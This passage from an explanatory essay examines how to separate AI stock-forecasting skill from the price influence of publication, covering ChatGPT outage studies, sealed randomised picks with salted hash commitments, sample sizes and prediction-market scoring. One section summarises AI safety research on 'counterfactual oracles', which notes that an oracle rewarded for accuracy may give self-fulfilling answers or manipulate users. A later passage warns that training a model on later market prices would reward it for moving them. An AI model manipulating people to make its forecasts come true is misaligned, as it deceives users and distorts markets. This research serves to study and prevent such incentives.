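He describes ChatGPT as a "belief homogenizer", meaning that it gives many people the same view at the same time. If so, investors should disagree more when it is down. All three of He's measures of disagreement rose during outages, but they are indirect, because they are based on trading volume. Two of them subtract whole-market turnover from retail turnover in one share. If professionals trade less during outages, as Cheng, Lin and Zhao found, these two measures could rise even if individual investors' opinions didn't change.

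Prices provide more direct evidence. He calculated how much of the variation in five-minute returns a single common movement could explain. Among companies in the same industry, it explained 20.8% on comparison days and 14.1% during outages. Across the whole market, it explained 17.0% and 11.4%. The same measure changed much less for individual investors' balance of buying and selling. Across the market, the largest common movement in that balance explained 3.2% of the variation on comparison days and 3.0% during outages, a difference that chance could easily produce. Shares clearly moved together less during outages, but this may not be because fewer individuals were following the same advice.

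Different chatbots also give different advice. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, asked six companies' models how news headlines from 2023 and 2024 would affect share prices. When the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, four models predicted that AMC's shares would rise the next day, but OpenAI's and Google's predicted a fall. Across the sample, returns over the following week, excluding the first day, were 0.12% lower for each standard deviation increase in the models' disagreement. This may be because pessimists often can't sell short, so optimists set the price at first and it later falls.

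That relationship weakened by 67% during ChatGPT outages. This result links market prices to what the models concluded as well as to whether a chatbot was running. It is also hard to reconcile with the near-unanimous Buy recommendations that Zhang found among three models. The difference may be due to the questions, since Zhang collected recommendations on large companies whose shares had mostly been rising, whereas Cheng, Hu and Li asked about individual headlines, many of them ambiguous.

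Evidence from Italy suggests that access to ChatGPT doesn't make investors' portfolios more alike. The country's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked from 31 March to 28 April 2023. Even-Tov, Lourie and Nekrasov studied individual brokerage accounts and found that the ban made investors' holdings more correlated and their portfolios more volatile, but didn't change their abnormal returns. Access to ChatGPT may therefore have helped some people to diversify, even if it also led many of them to trade at the same moment.

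### Information or overreaction

To find out whether ChatGPT's users were trading on real information, He tested what happened to prices after individual investors bought or sold. As with a published pick, a lasting price change suggests information, and a reversal suggests price pressure or overreaction. The measure of retail trading is the number of purchases minus the number of sales, divided by the total number of trades. It is negative when sales outnumber purchases and reaches −1 if every trade is a sale. A positive coefficient in the table therefore means that the price kept falling after heavy selling, and a negative one means that it rose.

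| He's estimates for retail selling | Next 5 minutes | Next 15 minutes | Next day | Next 3 days | Next 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT available | 0.009*** | 0.010** | −0.092 | −0.196** | −0.191** |
| Change during outages | −0.013* | −0.030* | +0.544* | +0.484* | +0.290 |
| Change on placebo dates, a day earlier | +0.003 | +0.011 | +0.222 | +0.313 | +0.507* |

*Significant at the 10% (\*), 5% (\*\*) or 1% (\*\*\*) level.*

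With ChatGPT available, prices kept falling for a few minutes after heavy selling but were higher three to five days later. During outages, this rebound disappeared. The three-day figure changed from −0.196 to +0.288 (−0.196 + 0.484), which means prices continued to fall. He concludes that ChatGPT had led individuals to sell too much at once.

This conclusion is weaker than He's abstract suggests. None of the outage changes in the table is significant at the 5% level. The placebo dates also show changes in the same direction over one to five days, and the three-day placebo change is about two-thirds as large as the outage change. Some of this similarity is unavoidable because the days after a placebo date include the outage itself.

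The overreaction result also applies only to selling. He reports no significant outage effect for buying, but the same set of estimates includes a significant three-day change of −0.545 (t-statistic −2.79). Shares that individuals bought during outages did worse over the next three days than shares they bought when ChatGPT was available, which, if anything, suggests ChatGPT was helping buyers. This is one result among fourteen and could be due to chance, but it matters here because most AI stock services publish mainly buy picks.

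Two further tests support He's interpretation more strongly. In the first, He removed the part of selling that earlier trades or price movements could predict. The three-day outage change in the remaining part was 0.670, significant at the 1% level. In the second, the effect was significantly smaller for companies with more news in the previous 30 days, perhaps because ChatGPT gives more varied answers when it has more material.

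CXO Advisory's *AIs Changing Markets?* describes a similar pattern in research by Stanco and Chung. After ChatGPT's launch, shares with plenty of public information became easier to trade and more efficiently priced, while other shares changed little. That study compares the year before the launch with the year after, so other changes over that period could have contributed. Still, both studies suggest that a chatbot is most useful, or least harmful, for companies with a lot of public information. A service that favours obscure companies may help its followers less and influence those companies' share prices more.

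### The same quiet market, explained two ways

One study found that during ChatGPT outages, *price impact* (how much prices move in response to each trade) fell by 15%, volatility fell by about 9%, and the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices narrowed. Cheng, Lin and Zhao also found declines in price impact and volatility, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion.

They argue that an outage deprives well-informed traders of a research tool, so dealers expect to lose less to them and prices move less with each order. He argues that without ChatGPT, individuals went back to trading against recent price movements, buying what had fallen overnight and selling what had risen, which makes it easier for others to buy and sell. Both explanations predict a calmer market, so observing one doesn't favor either explanation.

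Part of the drop in volatility during outages may have nothing to do with ChatGPT. He estimates that market-wide volatility was 27.5% lower during outages, while company-specific volatility was 12.1% lower. He takes this as a sign that ChatGPT turns scattered individual mistakes into a risk for the whole market. But a fall of about 6% in retail trading seems too small to explain such a large drop in market-wide volatility. Turbulent comparison days, such as those after the bank failure, would produce the same pattern.

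In the 2024 version of their paper, Cheng, Lin and Zhao estimated how much each share's investors relied on AI from how far its trading volume fell during outages. They found that more AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run, meaning they better reflected the company's underlying business. However, reliance on ChatGPT wasn't random, and the companies whose investors used it most may have differed in other ways.

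These findings can be compatible with He's. Individuals might sell too much for a few days, while professionals use the same tool to work through a long financial report and move the price closer to its proper value. *Generative AI and Asset Management* also suggests that the benefits depend on who uses the tool, since hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 2–4% a year higher than those that didn't, while other kinds of fund gained nothing.

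A longer interruption, Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT, had the opposite effect on trading costs. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that the gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares widened during the ban, especially for companies with few professional investors or analysts. Analysts based in Italy also issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. An investor can postpone a trade during a two-hour outage, but over four weeks some research never gets done, and dealers and investors know less about each company.

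We can learn less about the effect of advice alone from Italy's ChatGPT ban than from a short outage, because the ban also affected the companies. Shares of Italian companies whose work relied most on AI lost about 9% relative to those of less exposed companies. A short outage hardly changes what a company is worth.

### When more users make prices worse

Cheng told Lee that the gain in efficiency came from relatively few people using ChatGPT to trade, and that if everybody relied on one tool, there would "only be one voice in the market". *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* develops this idea in a model where AI brings better information into prices but also makes traders' errors more alike. In the model, efficiency rises and then falls as more people adopt AI.

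A simpler calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a fraction *a* of the money in a market follows one AI model, and the price is the weighted average of that model's estimate and everyone else's. The model's error has standard deviation *c*, and the average error of the other traders has standard deviation *u*. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the error in the price is

*a*²*c*² + (1 − *a*)²*u*².

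This is smallest when *a* = *u*²/(*u*² + *c*²). If *c* is 5% and *u* is 10%, the best level of adoption is 80%. The typical error in the price falls from 10% with no AI to about 4.5% at 80% adoption, then rises to 5% when everyone follows the model. Although the model is twice as accurate as the other traders, the price is still slightly more accurate when some traders form independent opinions.

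*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* uses ChatGPT outages to test the theory. Prices took longer to absorb information during outages, which supports Cheng, Lin and Zhao. Companies more exposed to ChatGPT also gained more efficiency after its launch, but the gain peaked after about 10.5 months, in October 2023. That date is a poor guide to the market of 2026. In the formula above, a more accurate model has a smaller *c*, which raises the best level of adoption. But if several popular models make the same errors, their users count as followers of a single model.

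In the simulated market of Ross and colleagues, prices kept becoming more efficient as well-informed models replaced random traders, until all the random traders were gone. But those traders did no research, whereas a real market would lose some independent research if analysts asked a chatbot instead of doing their own.

### AI-written posts and their readers

Outages show what happens when private advice disappears. Published posts are closer to a stock service's picks, because many people read the same text. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares two American investment sites between June 2022 and December 2024: Seeking Alpha, a subscription site whose editors review every article, and WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum where anyone can post without review. GPTZero, a commercial detector that was 98% accurate on a test set of human and AI texts,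 estimated the probability that AI had written each item. The average probability peaked at 13.7% on Seeking Alpha in late 2023 and reached 7.1% on WallStreetBets by the end of 2024.

On Seeking Alpha, highly bullish AI-written articles preceded a return of 0.35% over the following week, and the gain didn't reverse. The tone of other articles didn't predict returns in this way. Writers were more likely to use AI when a company had little news or few analysts, which may be when a summary of scattered facts is most valuable. Readers' comments also became more alike after an AI-written article.

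An earlier version of the same research, *Social Finance in the Age of AI* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, July 2025), found that AI-written items predicted no future returns on either site. The 0.35% figure appeared only in the December version, so it needs confirmation from new data. It also doesn't separate foresight from influence. The researchers suggest that prices adjusted gradually, either because investors noticed the articles or because later news confirmed them. If nobody had read an article, only later news would have raised the price.

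On WallStreetBets, by contrast, volume and volatility were unusually high in the five trading days after an AI-written post. The odds that a share would have its biggest daily gain in 21 days rose by 18%, and the odds of such a gain that also ranked in the top tenth of the market rose by 44%. But AI use there was 44–55% higher after heavy buying by individuals. The posts may have followed existing excitement, in which case much of the later trading would have happened without them.

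The contrast suggests that an evaluator can't assume a forecaster's influence on one site will be the same on another. The editors, the readers and the writers' motives all differ between the two sites, so the comparison can't show which of them made the difference.

### Newer outages and single forecasters

Most of the outage evidence concerns the ChatGPT of 2023 and 2024. Neither He nor Cheng, Lin and Zhao could see what investors asked or what ChatGPT answered, so they had to infer from trading whether investors used the advice. Investors can also switch to a rival during an outage, and if it gives the same advice, trading will hardly change even though AI is still influencing it. For this reason, He treats the estimates as a lower bound. That is reasonable as an allowance for switching, but it doesn't solve the problem of unusual comparison days.

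A newer study design helps account for investors switching to another chatbot when one goes down. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes how Lu, Xu and Vulicevic collected outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025. They separated severe failures at one company from failures at several, and focused on outages that coincided with news and continued past the market's close. Investors have fewer alternatives when several chatbots are down. If prices respond more slowly to news on those days than when only one chatbot fails, switching has probably hidden part of the effect in the older studies.

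Researchers will have many newer outages to study. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026) reports that days of serious disruption across four AI services rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT for two. The article attributes the increase partly to heavier workloads. That complicates this method because, if a service tends to fail when many people need it, its outages may coincide with busy market days. Researchers will therefore need to know the cause of each outage.

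Even a perfect study of this kind would measure the average effect of access to a chatbot across millions of different questions, not whether the chatbot was right about any company or how far one forecast moved one price. A single forecaster's outages are more useful for measuring those things. Suppose a stock service settles its picks overnight and releases them at 9:35 each morning, but on twelve mornings its website and alerts fail until noon. Nobody can read the picks during those hours, so the chosen stocks' abnormal returns between 9:35 and noon on those mornings estimate what happens without publication.

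If the shares' daily volatility is 3%, their returns over those hours have a standard deviation of about 1.8%. The average of twelve independent picks then has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to show whether a usual morning jump of 4% has disappeared, but not to detect an effect of half a point. The evaluator should also check whether the shares jump when the service comes back at noon. If they do and there is no other news, publication is probably moving the price, whether through information or influence.

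## Sealed forecasts and randomised publication

The invented service used a coin toss to withhold some of its picks deliberately, as a website fault does by accident. Its sealed picks therefore show what the published ones would have earned without publication, apart from chance differences.

The design has five steps:

1. The service settles on all its picks, and on the day 0 and scoring window for each.
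2. It commits to the whole list in a form that nobody can read yet or alter later.
3. A random draw that the service can't influence divides the list in two.
4. The service publishes one part and keeps the other sealed until the scoring window closes.
5. It then opens every sealed pick, and an evaluator scores both groups by the same method.

A service has to commit to its forecasts before the random draw decides which half to publish and which to seal. If the service knew the result first, it could put its weaker forecasts in the sealed half or replace a forecast after seeing its assignment.

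### Committing without revealing

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) gives the two properties that a cryptographic commitment needs. It must be *hiding*, meaning it reveals nothing about its contents, and *binding*, meaning nobody can later open it to show something else. The usual tool is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a 64-character string, its fingerprint. Changing one comma changes the fingerprint, and there is no practical way to find a second file with the same fingerprint. The service posts the fingerprint first and the file later, so anyone can check that they match.

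A plain hash would not hide something as short as a stock pick, because a follower could hash the word "buy" with the name of every listed company and look for a match. The service can prevent this by adding a *salt*, a random string, to each pick before hashing it. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026), a protocol for testing who spots new scientific fields early, uses a separate 16-byte salt for each entry in some of its lists. There are 2¹²⁸ possible salts of that length, far too many to try. Since each entry has its own hash, its owner can reveal one entry without exposing the rest, as randomised publication requires. The protocol also hashes the pool of candidates, so that nobody can later change the comparison group. A stock service could do the same with its control shares.

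Someone other than the forecaster needs to date the fingerprint. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky used a public archive of research papers to do this. In November 2010 they posted the fingerprints of a document naming 27 assets that they believed were in bubbles, with likely end dates for 25 of them. They waited until the following May to publish the document, to avoid problems of "liability, ethics and speculation", and promised to reveal every forecast, right or wrong. In *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (2025), Lei, Sornette and colleagues apply the same method to an undersea volcano off Oregon. They add forecasts about once a month and will publish them after the next eruption. A volcano can't react to a forecast, so here the seal prevents later revision and premature controversy.

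Both projects seal everything, so they can measure skill but not the announcement effect. They also leave some of the scoring until after the outcome. Woodard and colleagues graded their forecasts −1, 0 or 1 on a scale they called "somewhat subjective", and Lei and colleagues plan to develop their criteria for success once the forecasts are public. Sealing the scoring method along with the forecasts is safer.

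In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) tested language models that read news about S&P 500 companies. They fixed their analysis with a hash before unlocking the returns for January to July 2026. One model's readings had an average daily correlation with share movements of 0.065 in the last period used for choosing methods, and 0.020 in the locked period. The market may have changed, but some of the fall probably came from having chosen methods that happened to work earlier, so a forecasting record can be misleading even when nobody follows the forecasts.

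Even with a commitment, a forecaster can seal "up" in one file and "down" in another, then open whichever turns out right. A service can prevent this by announcing a single numbered series in advance and accepting that any unopened pick counts as a failure.

### Splitting the four-point jump

Let *P*, *S* and *C* be the average abnormal returns of the published picks, sealed picks and matched controls over days 0 to 60, and let *J* be the published picks' jump over days 0 and 1, less that of their controls. Then

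*J* = (*S* − *C*) + (*P* − *S*) + [*J* − (*P* − *C*)].

The first term estimates skill, the second estimates the announcement effect that remains at day 60, and the third is the part of the jump that has faded by then.

| Part of the invented 4.0-point jump | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Gain that would have come anyway | 1.0 − 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Change caused by publication and still present at day 60 | 1.5 − 1.0 | 0.5 |
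| Change that faded by day 60 | 4.0 − (1.5 − 0.4) | 2.9 |

On these figures, skill accounts for 15% of the jump that the service would advertise. The reversal test alone gave an estimate of 1.5 points of information, which the controls and sealed picks reduce to 0.6.

This reading assumes that the information in a sealed pick reaches prices by some other route within 60 days, perhaps through an earnings report. If only half of it does, the information is worth 1.2 points, slightly more than the 1.1 that the published picks kept. The 0.5-point gap would then be information that publication brought into prices sooner, and followers would have had no lasting influence. Tracking both groups for longer helps to distinguish these cases, because the sealed picks should catch up if their information is only slow to reach prices, whereas lasting influence would keep the gap open.

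The result also applies only to the current rate of publication. If the service published all 200 picks, its followers would have less money for each one, and the average jump might be smaller.

### How many picks it takes

Only the 4.0-point total in the split is precise. A single pick's abnormal return over days 0 to 60 has a standard deviation of roughly 25%, including the error in estimating its expected return. With 100 independent sealed picks, the standard error is 25/√100 = 2.5 points, so the 95% interval for the 0.6 points of skill runs from −4.3 to +5.5. The 0.5-point difference between the groups has a standard error of 3.5 points, so its 95% interval runs from −6.4 to +7.4.

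To have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect *d* in a test at the 5% level, an evaluator needs about

*n* = (2.8σ/*d*)²

independent picks, where σ is the standard deviation of one pick's return. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the margin that gives an 80% chance of passing it. Comparing two groups takes twice that number in each.

| Invented effect | Standard deviation of one pick | Independent picks needed |
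|---|---|---|
| Skill of 0.6 points over 60 days | 25% | 13,600 sealed |
| Lasting announcement effect of 0.5 points | 25% | 39,000 in each group |
| Jump of 4.0 points over two days | 4.2% | 18 in each group |

The last row assumes that sealed picks hardly move during the first two days. A service that made 200 picks a year and sealed half of them would need about ten weeks to demonstrate its influence and 136 years to demonstrate its skill.

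Correlation between picks can make skill impossible to detect. As the number of picks grows, the standard error of their average approaches σ√ρ instead of zero, where ρ is the average correlation between any two picks. If ρ is 0.001, the standard error cannot fall below 0.8 points, which is more than the skill being measured. Issuing thousands of picks in one year is therefore no substitute for spreading them over many years and industries.

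A service might also prefer to seal only one pick in ten, but it would then need about 2.8 times as many picks in total to compare sealed and published picks as precisely as it could with an even split.

### Getting more from each forecast

Shorter horizons contain less noise. If all 0.6 points of information reached prices by day 5, about 1,200 sealed picks would be enough. But if the information arrived at a steady rate, only about a tenth of it would be in the price by then, and the requirement would rise above 100,000. Shortening the window makes sense when a known event, such as a results announcement, will reveal the information.

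Pairing picks removes some of the noise that similar shares have in common. The service names two companies in the same industry that it likes equally, and the draw decides which one it publishes. If their returns have a correlation of 0.2, the requirement falls from 39,000 picks in each group to about 31,000 pairs. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls to about 19,500 pairs. But readers of one pick are especially likely to buy a close substitute, so the most similar pairs are also the most exposed to spillovers.

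Questions that resolve yes or no can be much more efficient. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, designed a contest in which AI agents forecast events on the prediction market Polymarket. An agent's score on each question is the market's Brier score minus its own. If the market's probability is *b*, the agent's is *p* and the true probability is *q*, the variance of that score is

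4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)².

For even-odds events and a typical gap of 15 percentage points between the agent and the market, the lead on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. About 350 independent questions then give an 80% chance of detecting an average lead of 0.02 in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Detecting a lead of 0.01 takes about 1,400 questions. If the agent's probabilities are correct, about 620 would do, because its expected lead is the square of the gap, (*b* − *p*)², so a smaller lead implies a smaller gap and less noise.

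Realistic leads may be smaller still. In a simulation by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, three artificial forecasters with some knowledge of the true probabilities led the market by 0.003 to 0.005 after about 350 questions, and none of the leads was significant. The contest's agents submit salted hashes of their forecasts and reveal the forecasts after the entry deadline, which stops them from copying each other. To exclude the announcement effect, the forecasts would have to stay sealed until the event was decided.

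Company earnings are another good target because followers can't change a quarter's profit by buying the shares after the quarter has ended. An evaluator can therefore score published forecasts as well as sealed ones. The service should forecast the profit figure rather than the price reaction, which is noisy and which followers can influence. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tested AI agents on share prices before 598 earnings announcements. The agents mostly bought, and they earned about as much as buying before every announcement would have.

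Wang also gave a GPT-based model only a company's ticker symbol and the dates. It predicted the direction correctly for 59.2% of announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% after it. The difference presumably arose because the model had memorised some of the earlier results, a problem that sealing forecasts before the event avoids. Distinguishing 53.3% from a coin toss would take about 1,800 independent announcements.

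Skill is easier to see where outcomes are less noisy and forecasts can't move them. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had language models predict the results of economic studies, mostly randomised trials, from their published plans. On 862 results from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a benchmark that used the average effect from the other papers. None of this lead can be an announcement effect. However, results from the same paper are related, so they amount to far fewer than 862 independent tests, and an ability to predict trials may not carry over to shares.

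### An oracle scored only when nobody reads it

AI safety researchers proposed a similar lottery for a different reason. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers an "oracle", an AI system that can affect the world only through its answers to questions. If the oracle is rewarded for accurate answers, it may learn to give self-fulfilling answers or manipulate its users in other ways.

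Their *counterfactual oracle* removes this incentive. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the oracle's answer from everybody, and an automatic system later compares the answer with the outcome. The rest of the time people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward. If *I* is 1 when an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, the reward is

*I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *o* is the answer, *F* is the quantity in question and *S* is a proper scoring rule. Only erased answers can earn anything, and an erased answer can't affect *F* because nobody reads it. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads its answer. It chooses this answer without being able to count on an erasure, so people normally receive a forecast of the no-publication outcome.

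Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 when people read a prediction of 6. The network learned only from erased predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the predictions that people read. By the experiment's formula, the average squared error on the predictions people read should settle at about 19.

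A leaderboard based on published outcomes would penalise this network for doing what its designers wanted. A network trained on those outcomes would learn to forecast 10.5 for the same company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Its forecast would appear perfect, although 4.5 of the 10.5 would come from the forecast's own influence.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the result with a diagram of causes and effects. The oracle's answer can still change the actual world, but nothing in the actual world affects its reward, so it gains nothing by influencing the world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning. People can then read every answer, but they never observe what happens when an answer isn't published, so they can't directly check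 whether the system's model is right.

Learning was easy because the fictional profits contained no luck. If returns were as noisy as those of the invented picks, a stock-picking oracle that erased one answer in a hundred would need to give about 1.4 million answers before an evaluator could expect to detect 0.6 points of skill.

### GPT-4's unpublished signals

A forecast that exists only in a research file is nearly as good as a sealed one. Lopez-Lira and Tang used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 to label news headlines. For the first 17 months of the record, the public could not have asked the same model about the news, so people trading on its forecasts cannot have moved prices. After that, investors could give it the same headlines, so the record is only nearly free of this influence.

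The strategy for overnight news earned 0.34% on the first day, 0.19% on the second and nothing significant after that. Its Sharpe ratio of 2.97 over 32 months implies a t-statistic of about 4.8. Scoring many headlines over a single day each gave a clear result, which scoring 100 picks over 60 days could not. However, 0.26 percentage points of the first day's return came from betting against companies with bad news, and the strategy was unprofitable once each round trip of buying and selling cost 0.20%.

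The Sharpe ratio described earlier fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, which was more than half of its total decline. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that wider use of language models made prices adjust sooner, though they allow that market conditions could have contributed. But ChatGPT was not available until the end of November 2022, so it can explain little of that first fall. The ratios are also imprecise, with a standard error of about 1/√*T* when measured over *T* years. That is 2.0 for a single quarter and 1.6 for five months, so the later fall from 3.68 to 1.22 could easily be due to chance.

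More recent evidence is less favourable to the forecasters. Dehkordi and colleagues tested three commercial models on news published before the market opened, from January to July 2026. The models' readings of the news had correlations of 0.074 to 0.077 with the overnight price move but about zero with the move after the opening, so the price had already adjusted by the time a trader could buy at the open. The test covered only large companies, whereas the GPT-4 signals had worked best on small ones. Still, the returns that unpublished signals could have earned from 2021 to 2024 are a poor estimate of what a service could earn now.

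### How influence reaches sealed picks

The simplest way this design can fail is through a leak. If employees, favoured clients or the service's owners buy the shares named in sealed picks, those shares receive part of the announcement effect. The skill estimate is then too high, and the measured difference between published and sealed picks is too small. An event study of the sealed picks can expose a large leak, since those shares should not regularly jump on the days when the picks would have been published.

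Similar models cause a subtler problem, which Armstrong and O'Rourke anticipated. They warn against putting the same question to a second oracle when the first one's answer is erased, because the first oracle would then predict what happens when people read the second one's answer rather than when they read neither. A stock service has the same problem if it seals a pick while popular chatbots recommend the same share and their followers raise the price.

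That rise counts as skill under the definition used here, because it would have happened without the service's own publication. But several services could each get credit for the others' influence. An evaluator can record what popular models recommend each day and separately score the sealed picks that no other model shared. To remove the influence entirely, the services would have to seal the same shares at the same time.

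Followers' buying can also spill over from published picks to similar sealed ones, as it can to controls. Suppose this added 0.3 points to the invented service's sealed picks and nothing to the controls. The true skill would be 0.3 points instead of the estimated 0.6, and the lasting announcement effect would be 0.8 instead of 0.5. If readers sold sealed shares to pay for published ones, the estimates would instead understate skill and overstate the announcement effect. Publishing or sealing whole industries together reduces spillovers but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

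The operator should not be able to influence the draw. One method is to combine each pick's fingerprint with the winning numbers of a public lottery held after the commitment, and publish the pick if the hash of the combination is even. The evaluator should keep each pick in the group that the draw assigned it to, even if the operator loses confidence in it and never publishes it. Otherwise the operator could improve the published group's score by dropping doubtful picks.

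Both groups must also come from the same run of the model. Wang found that two runs of a trading agent that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, about ten times the lasting effect in the invented example.

### The cost of withholding a warning

A subscriber who loses money on a company that the service secretly expected to fail has a reasonable complaint. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a more serious medical version of this problem, involving a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors can lower the risk for women with high scores by giving them aspirin. If researchers then update the score using those women's records, it will underestimate the risk for similar women in future.

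The proposed remedy is a *holdout set*, a random group of patients who receive normal care but no score. A small group makes the updated score inaccurate, but a larger one denies more patients the benefit of a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the total cost need only grow in proportion to *N*^(2/3) for a population of size *N*, so a population a thousand times larger would have about a hundred times the cost. They argue that giving everyone a score can do more harm, because everyone would eventually depend on a misleading one.

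*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of choosing which patients go without a score. A simple random sample gives the most representative results, but the patients have not agreed to it. Assigning whole hospitals or districts makes care depend on where people live. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choice but produces an unrepresentative group. If going without a score could seriously harm patients, even their consent may not justify withholding it.

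A stock service can obtain consent more easily by telling subscribers when they join that it seals a random share of its picks. It can also exempt urgent warnings, such as signs of fraud, if it sets the rule before the draw and excludes those forecasts from both the sealed and published groups. The estimate of skill then applies only to the remaining forecasts. If the service only wants to measure its immediate influence, it can seal picks for two days and then release them. If the jump were as large as in the invented example, this would mean delaying about 18 picks.

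## Scoring forecasts of elections, epidemics and other events outside the stock market

Most questions on public forecasting leaderboards concern events such as elections or disease outbreaks, which have no share price, but people can bet on many of these events in prediction markets such as Kalshi. If a contract that pays $1 when the event happens costs 40 cents, traders as a group are treating the event as about 40% likely. An evaluator can measure how far this price moves when a forecast appears, check whether the move reverses, and compare it with price changes on similar questions over the same hours.

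The market model has little use here, because a contract's price should stay the same on average until there is news. But every question eventually gets an answer, so evaluators can check the forecast against it, which they can't do with shares. The answer is still hard to interpret when readers of the forecast can change the event.

### Jumps in a prediction market

A rise of five points matters little at 50%, but a rise from 1% to 6% makes the event six times as likely. An evaluator can put such moves on a common scale by converting prices to *log-odds*. The jump at publication is

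ln(*m*₁/(1 − *m*₁)) − ln(*m*₀/(1 − *m*₀)),

where *m*₀ is the last price before publication and *m*₁ is the price a fixed time later, such as two hours. The rise from 50% to 55% is a jump of 0.20, and the rise from 1% to 6% is a jump of 1.84. The scale follows from Bayes' rule. Evidence that is twice as likely to appear if the event is coming as if it isn't adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the log-odds, whatever the starting probability.

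Price moves at placebo times for the same contract show whether a jump is unusual. The placebo times should come from the same week as the jump if possible, because prices often move more as a question nears its end.

Log-odds are less suitable for testing whether the jump reverses. They tend to move away from zero over time even in a perfectly efficient market, because the contract must finish at 0 or 1. An evaluator could mistake this for drift, so it is better to measure the later movement in percentage points.

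An error by the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight provided a natural event study. On the night of the 2018 American elections, its live forecast handled partial vote counts incorrectly, and at about 8:15 p.m. it gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021) report in *Projecting Confidence* that the Republicans' price on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and that yields on US government bonds briefly jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The Republicans lost the House. As with RavenPack's mislabelled articles, good information in the forecast can't explain these moves. Traders could see the same partial counts, though, and some may have misread them on their own.

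### What the final answer adds

Because prediction-market questions resolve to yes or no, an evaluator with many questions can test whether the market's Brier score was better just after publication of the forecasts than just before.

Let λ be the part of the jump that reflects information, so that the true probability is *m*₀ + λ(*m*₁ − *m*₀). The market's Brier score should then improve by an average of

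(2λ − 1)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)².

A ten-point jump improves the score by 0.01 if it is all information and worsens it by 0.01 if none of it is. An evaluator needs about 200 independent questions with roughly even odds to have an 80% chance of telling these two cases apart in a test at the 5% level. With five-point jumps, the evaluator needs nearly 800.

The formula assumes that the price was sound before the forecast appeared. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a study that supports this assumption on average, based on about one million resolved questions on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Events that these platforms rated *p*% likely happened about *p*% of the time, a property called *calibration*. But the study also found consistent over- and underestimates in some highly consequential areas, so an evaluator should check calibration for the type of question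 being scored.

### Scoring against a price that the forecast moved

Because some questions take years to resolve, forecasts may be scored against the market price a month later, which can directly reward influence. Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening and the market price is also 40%. A popular forecaster with no information publishes 60%, and followers push the price to 55%.

| Squared error, hypothetical figures | Forecast of 60% | Old price of 40% |
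|---|---|---|
| Against the later price of 55% | 0.0025 | 0.0225 |
| Expected, against the actual outcome | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Scoring the forecast against the later price makes the forecaster seem to have seen what the market had missed, even though the forecast was less accurate about the outcome than the price was before the followers moved it.

The same problem can arise in training an AI system. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier project that trained a model mainly on market probabilities instead of outcomes. This does no harm while nobody follows the model. But if it had a large audience and its developers kept training it on later prices, the training would reward it for moving the market.

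Evaluators who must use market prices should take them from before the forecast was published. Subtracting the market's error from the forecaster's, a common way to adjust for question difficulty, can mislead if the market has already reacted to the forecast. If the price moves all the way to a skilled forecaster's published forecast, the two errors become equal and the forecaster appears to have added nothing.

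### How much credit copying the price earns

A forecaster can also get a good score by repeating the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much credit this earns on ForecastBench, the leaderboard that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The analysis used 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions and tested the 527 forecasters with at least 50 each.

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their answers are due. It scores each answer by its squared error minus that of the market price on the due date. It then adds a constant, *C*, equal to the market's average squared error, and converts the average result *A* to an index:

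100 × (1 − √(*A* + *C*)).

In August 2026, *C* was 0.0769. Copying the due-date price makes *A* zero and gives an index of 72.26. Copying the older price shown to forecasters, which is slightly less accurate, gives 70.93.

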